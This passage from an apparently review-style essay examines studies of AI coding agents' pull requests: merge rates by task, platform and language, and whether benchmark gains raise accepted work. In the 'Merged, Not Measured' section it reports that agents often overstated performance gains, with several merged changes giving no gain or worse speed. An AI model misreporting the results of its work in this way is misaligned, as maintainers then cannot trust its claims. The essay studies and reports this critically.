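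Other studies mostly compare types of task. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used a language model and a clustering method to sort 9,428 agent pull requests in Python repositories into 24 topics. Projects usually merged more than 80% of the pull requests about documentation, dependencies, or build and continuous-integration systems, but a lower share of those about language-model features or the evaluation of machine-learning models. The study controls for repository when it compares agents but not when it compares topics, so the lower rates could come from machine-learning projects being stricter about what they merge.

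*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found higher acceptance for changes to documentation and build configuration than for changes to what the software does. This provides little evidence about build tools as a domain, because changing a project's build settings is much easier than writing the program that interprets them.

Acceptance patterns can differ even between closely related kinds of software. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) reports that acceptance on Android varied by type of work, from 100% for translations to 75% for fixes and lower still for new features, but found no significant differences between types of work on iOS.

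Acceptance also varies by programming language. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) reports merge rates of 82.7% for Go, 76.1% for Python, 59.2% for TypeScript and 57.8% for C#. But the Go figure covers 10,107 pull requests from only 242 repositories, or about 42 per repository, compared with nine for TypeScript and C#. A few active Go projects that merge pull requests readily could account for much of the difference.

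### A merge does not show that the code works

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 agent pull requests from 582 repositories that tried to make software faster. Projects merged 57% of the closed requests. Acceptance ranged from 33% to 84% depending on how often the repository had previously merged agents' other pull requests. The kind of inefficiency, the tests and the reported measurements showed no comparable relationship with acceptance.

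The researchers then ran some of the changes themselves. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine produced no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs its tests did not cover. Of the 23 rejected changes that ran, only six delivered what the agents had claimed, though the 23 were tested mostly on workloads that agents had built.

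In more recent data, projects still accept agents' performance work less often than humans'. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 agent and 1,130 human performance pull requests from a period ending in June 2026. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the humans'. Both groups came from projects that met the same selection criteria, but the study did not compare agents and humans within each repository, so its results could have the same problem as the overall rates for infrastructure code.

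### Do higher scores lead to more accepted work?

The most direct test of whether benchmark gains carry over to working repositories comes from a US export control directive that made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days in June 2026. Most of its users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro against Fable 5's 80.0%. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension. It compared changes in their merge rate with changes over the same days among 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between developers and of anything that affected both groups equally.

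Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also studied developers who switched to newer Claude models during 2026. Across five upgrades, their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2), although the newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-bench Pro where both models had published scores. Developers who switched had 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't, which was also not significant (−4.9% to 10.2%).

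These results are weaker evidence against the benchmark than they appear. Developers who switched were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests merged, so the rate could hardly rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension analysis, developers had merged 95% themselves. The merge rate therefore mainly shows whether developers were satisfied with their own agents' work. Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks that older models can already do. If so, a better model could solve harder problems without changing these figures. The number of merged pull requests has no such ceiling, but its interval is wide enough to include a gain of 10%.

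The study also shows that a field ranking can mislead. On seven days in July and August, pull requests naming Opus 4.8 had a merge rate 2.6 points higher than those naming Fable 5. Within the same developer and repository, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant.

Studies that correlate test scores with developers' behaviour mostly concern code suggestions in an editor, which is simpler than the work agents do. *Copilot Arena* (2025) ranked ten models by which suggestions developers chose, and this ranking had a correlation of at most 0.1 with most of the fixed coding benchmarks in the study. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) found correlations of about 0.1 between scores on 19 test cases and the numbers of suggestions developers saw and accepted. With nine or ten models, a correlation of 0.1 has a 95% interval from roughly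 −0.6 to 0.7, so neither result rules out a strong relationship. Cursor says its own benchmark matches its users' experience more closely than public benchmarks do, but the company sells a coding editor and has an interest in that conclusion.

None of these studies compares agents' benchmark scores on one kind of software with how often projects of that kind accept their work, so they cannot show whether a good score on database tasks predicts useful work on a database engine. Russo proposes that a project try an agent for a few weeks and record how quickly the project resolves the agent's pull requests compared with human ones. Russo hypothesizes that this would predict later problems, such as reversed or abandoned changes, better than the agent's benchmark score, but the study did not test this.
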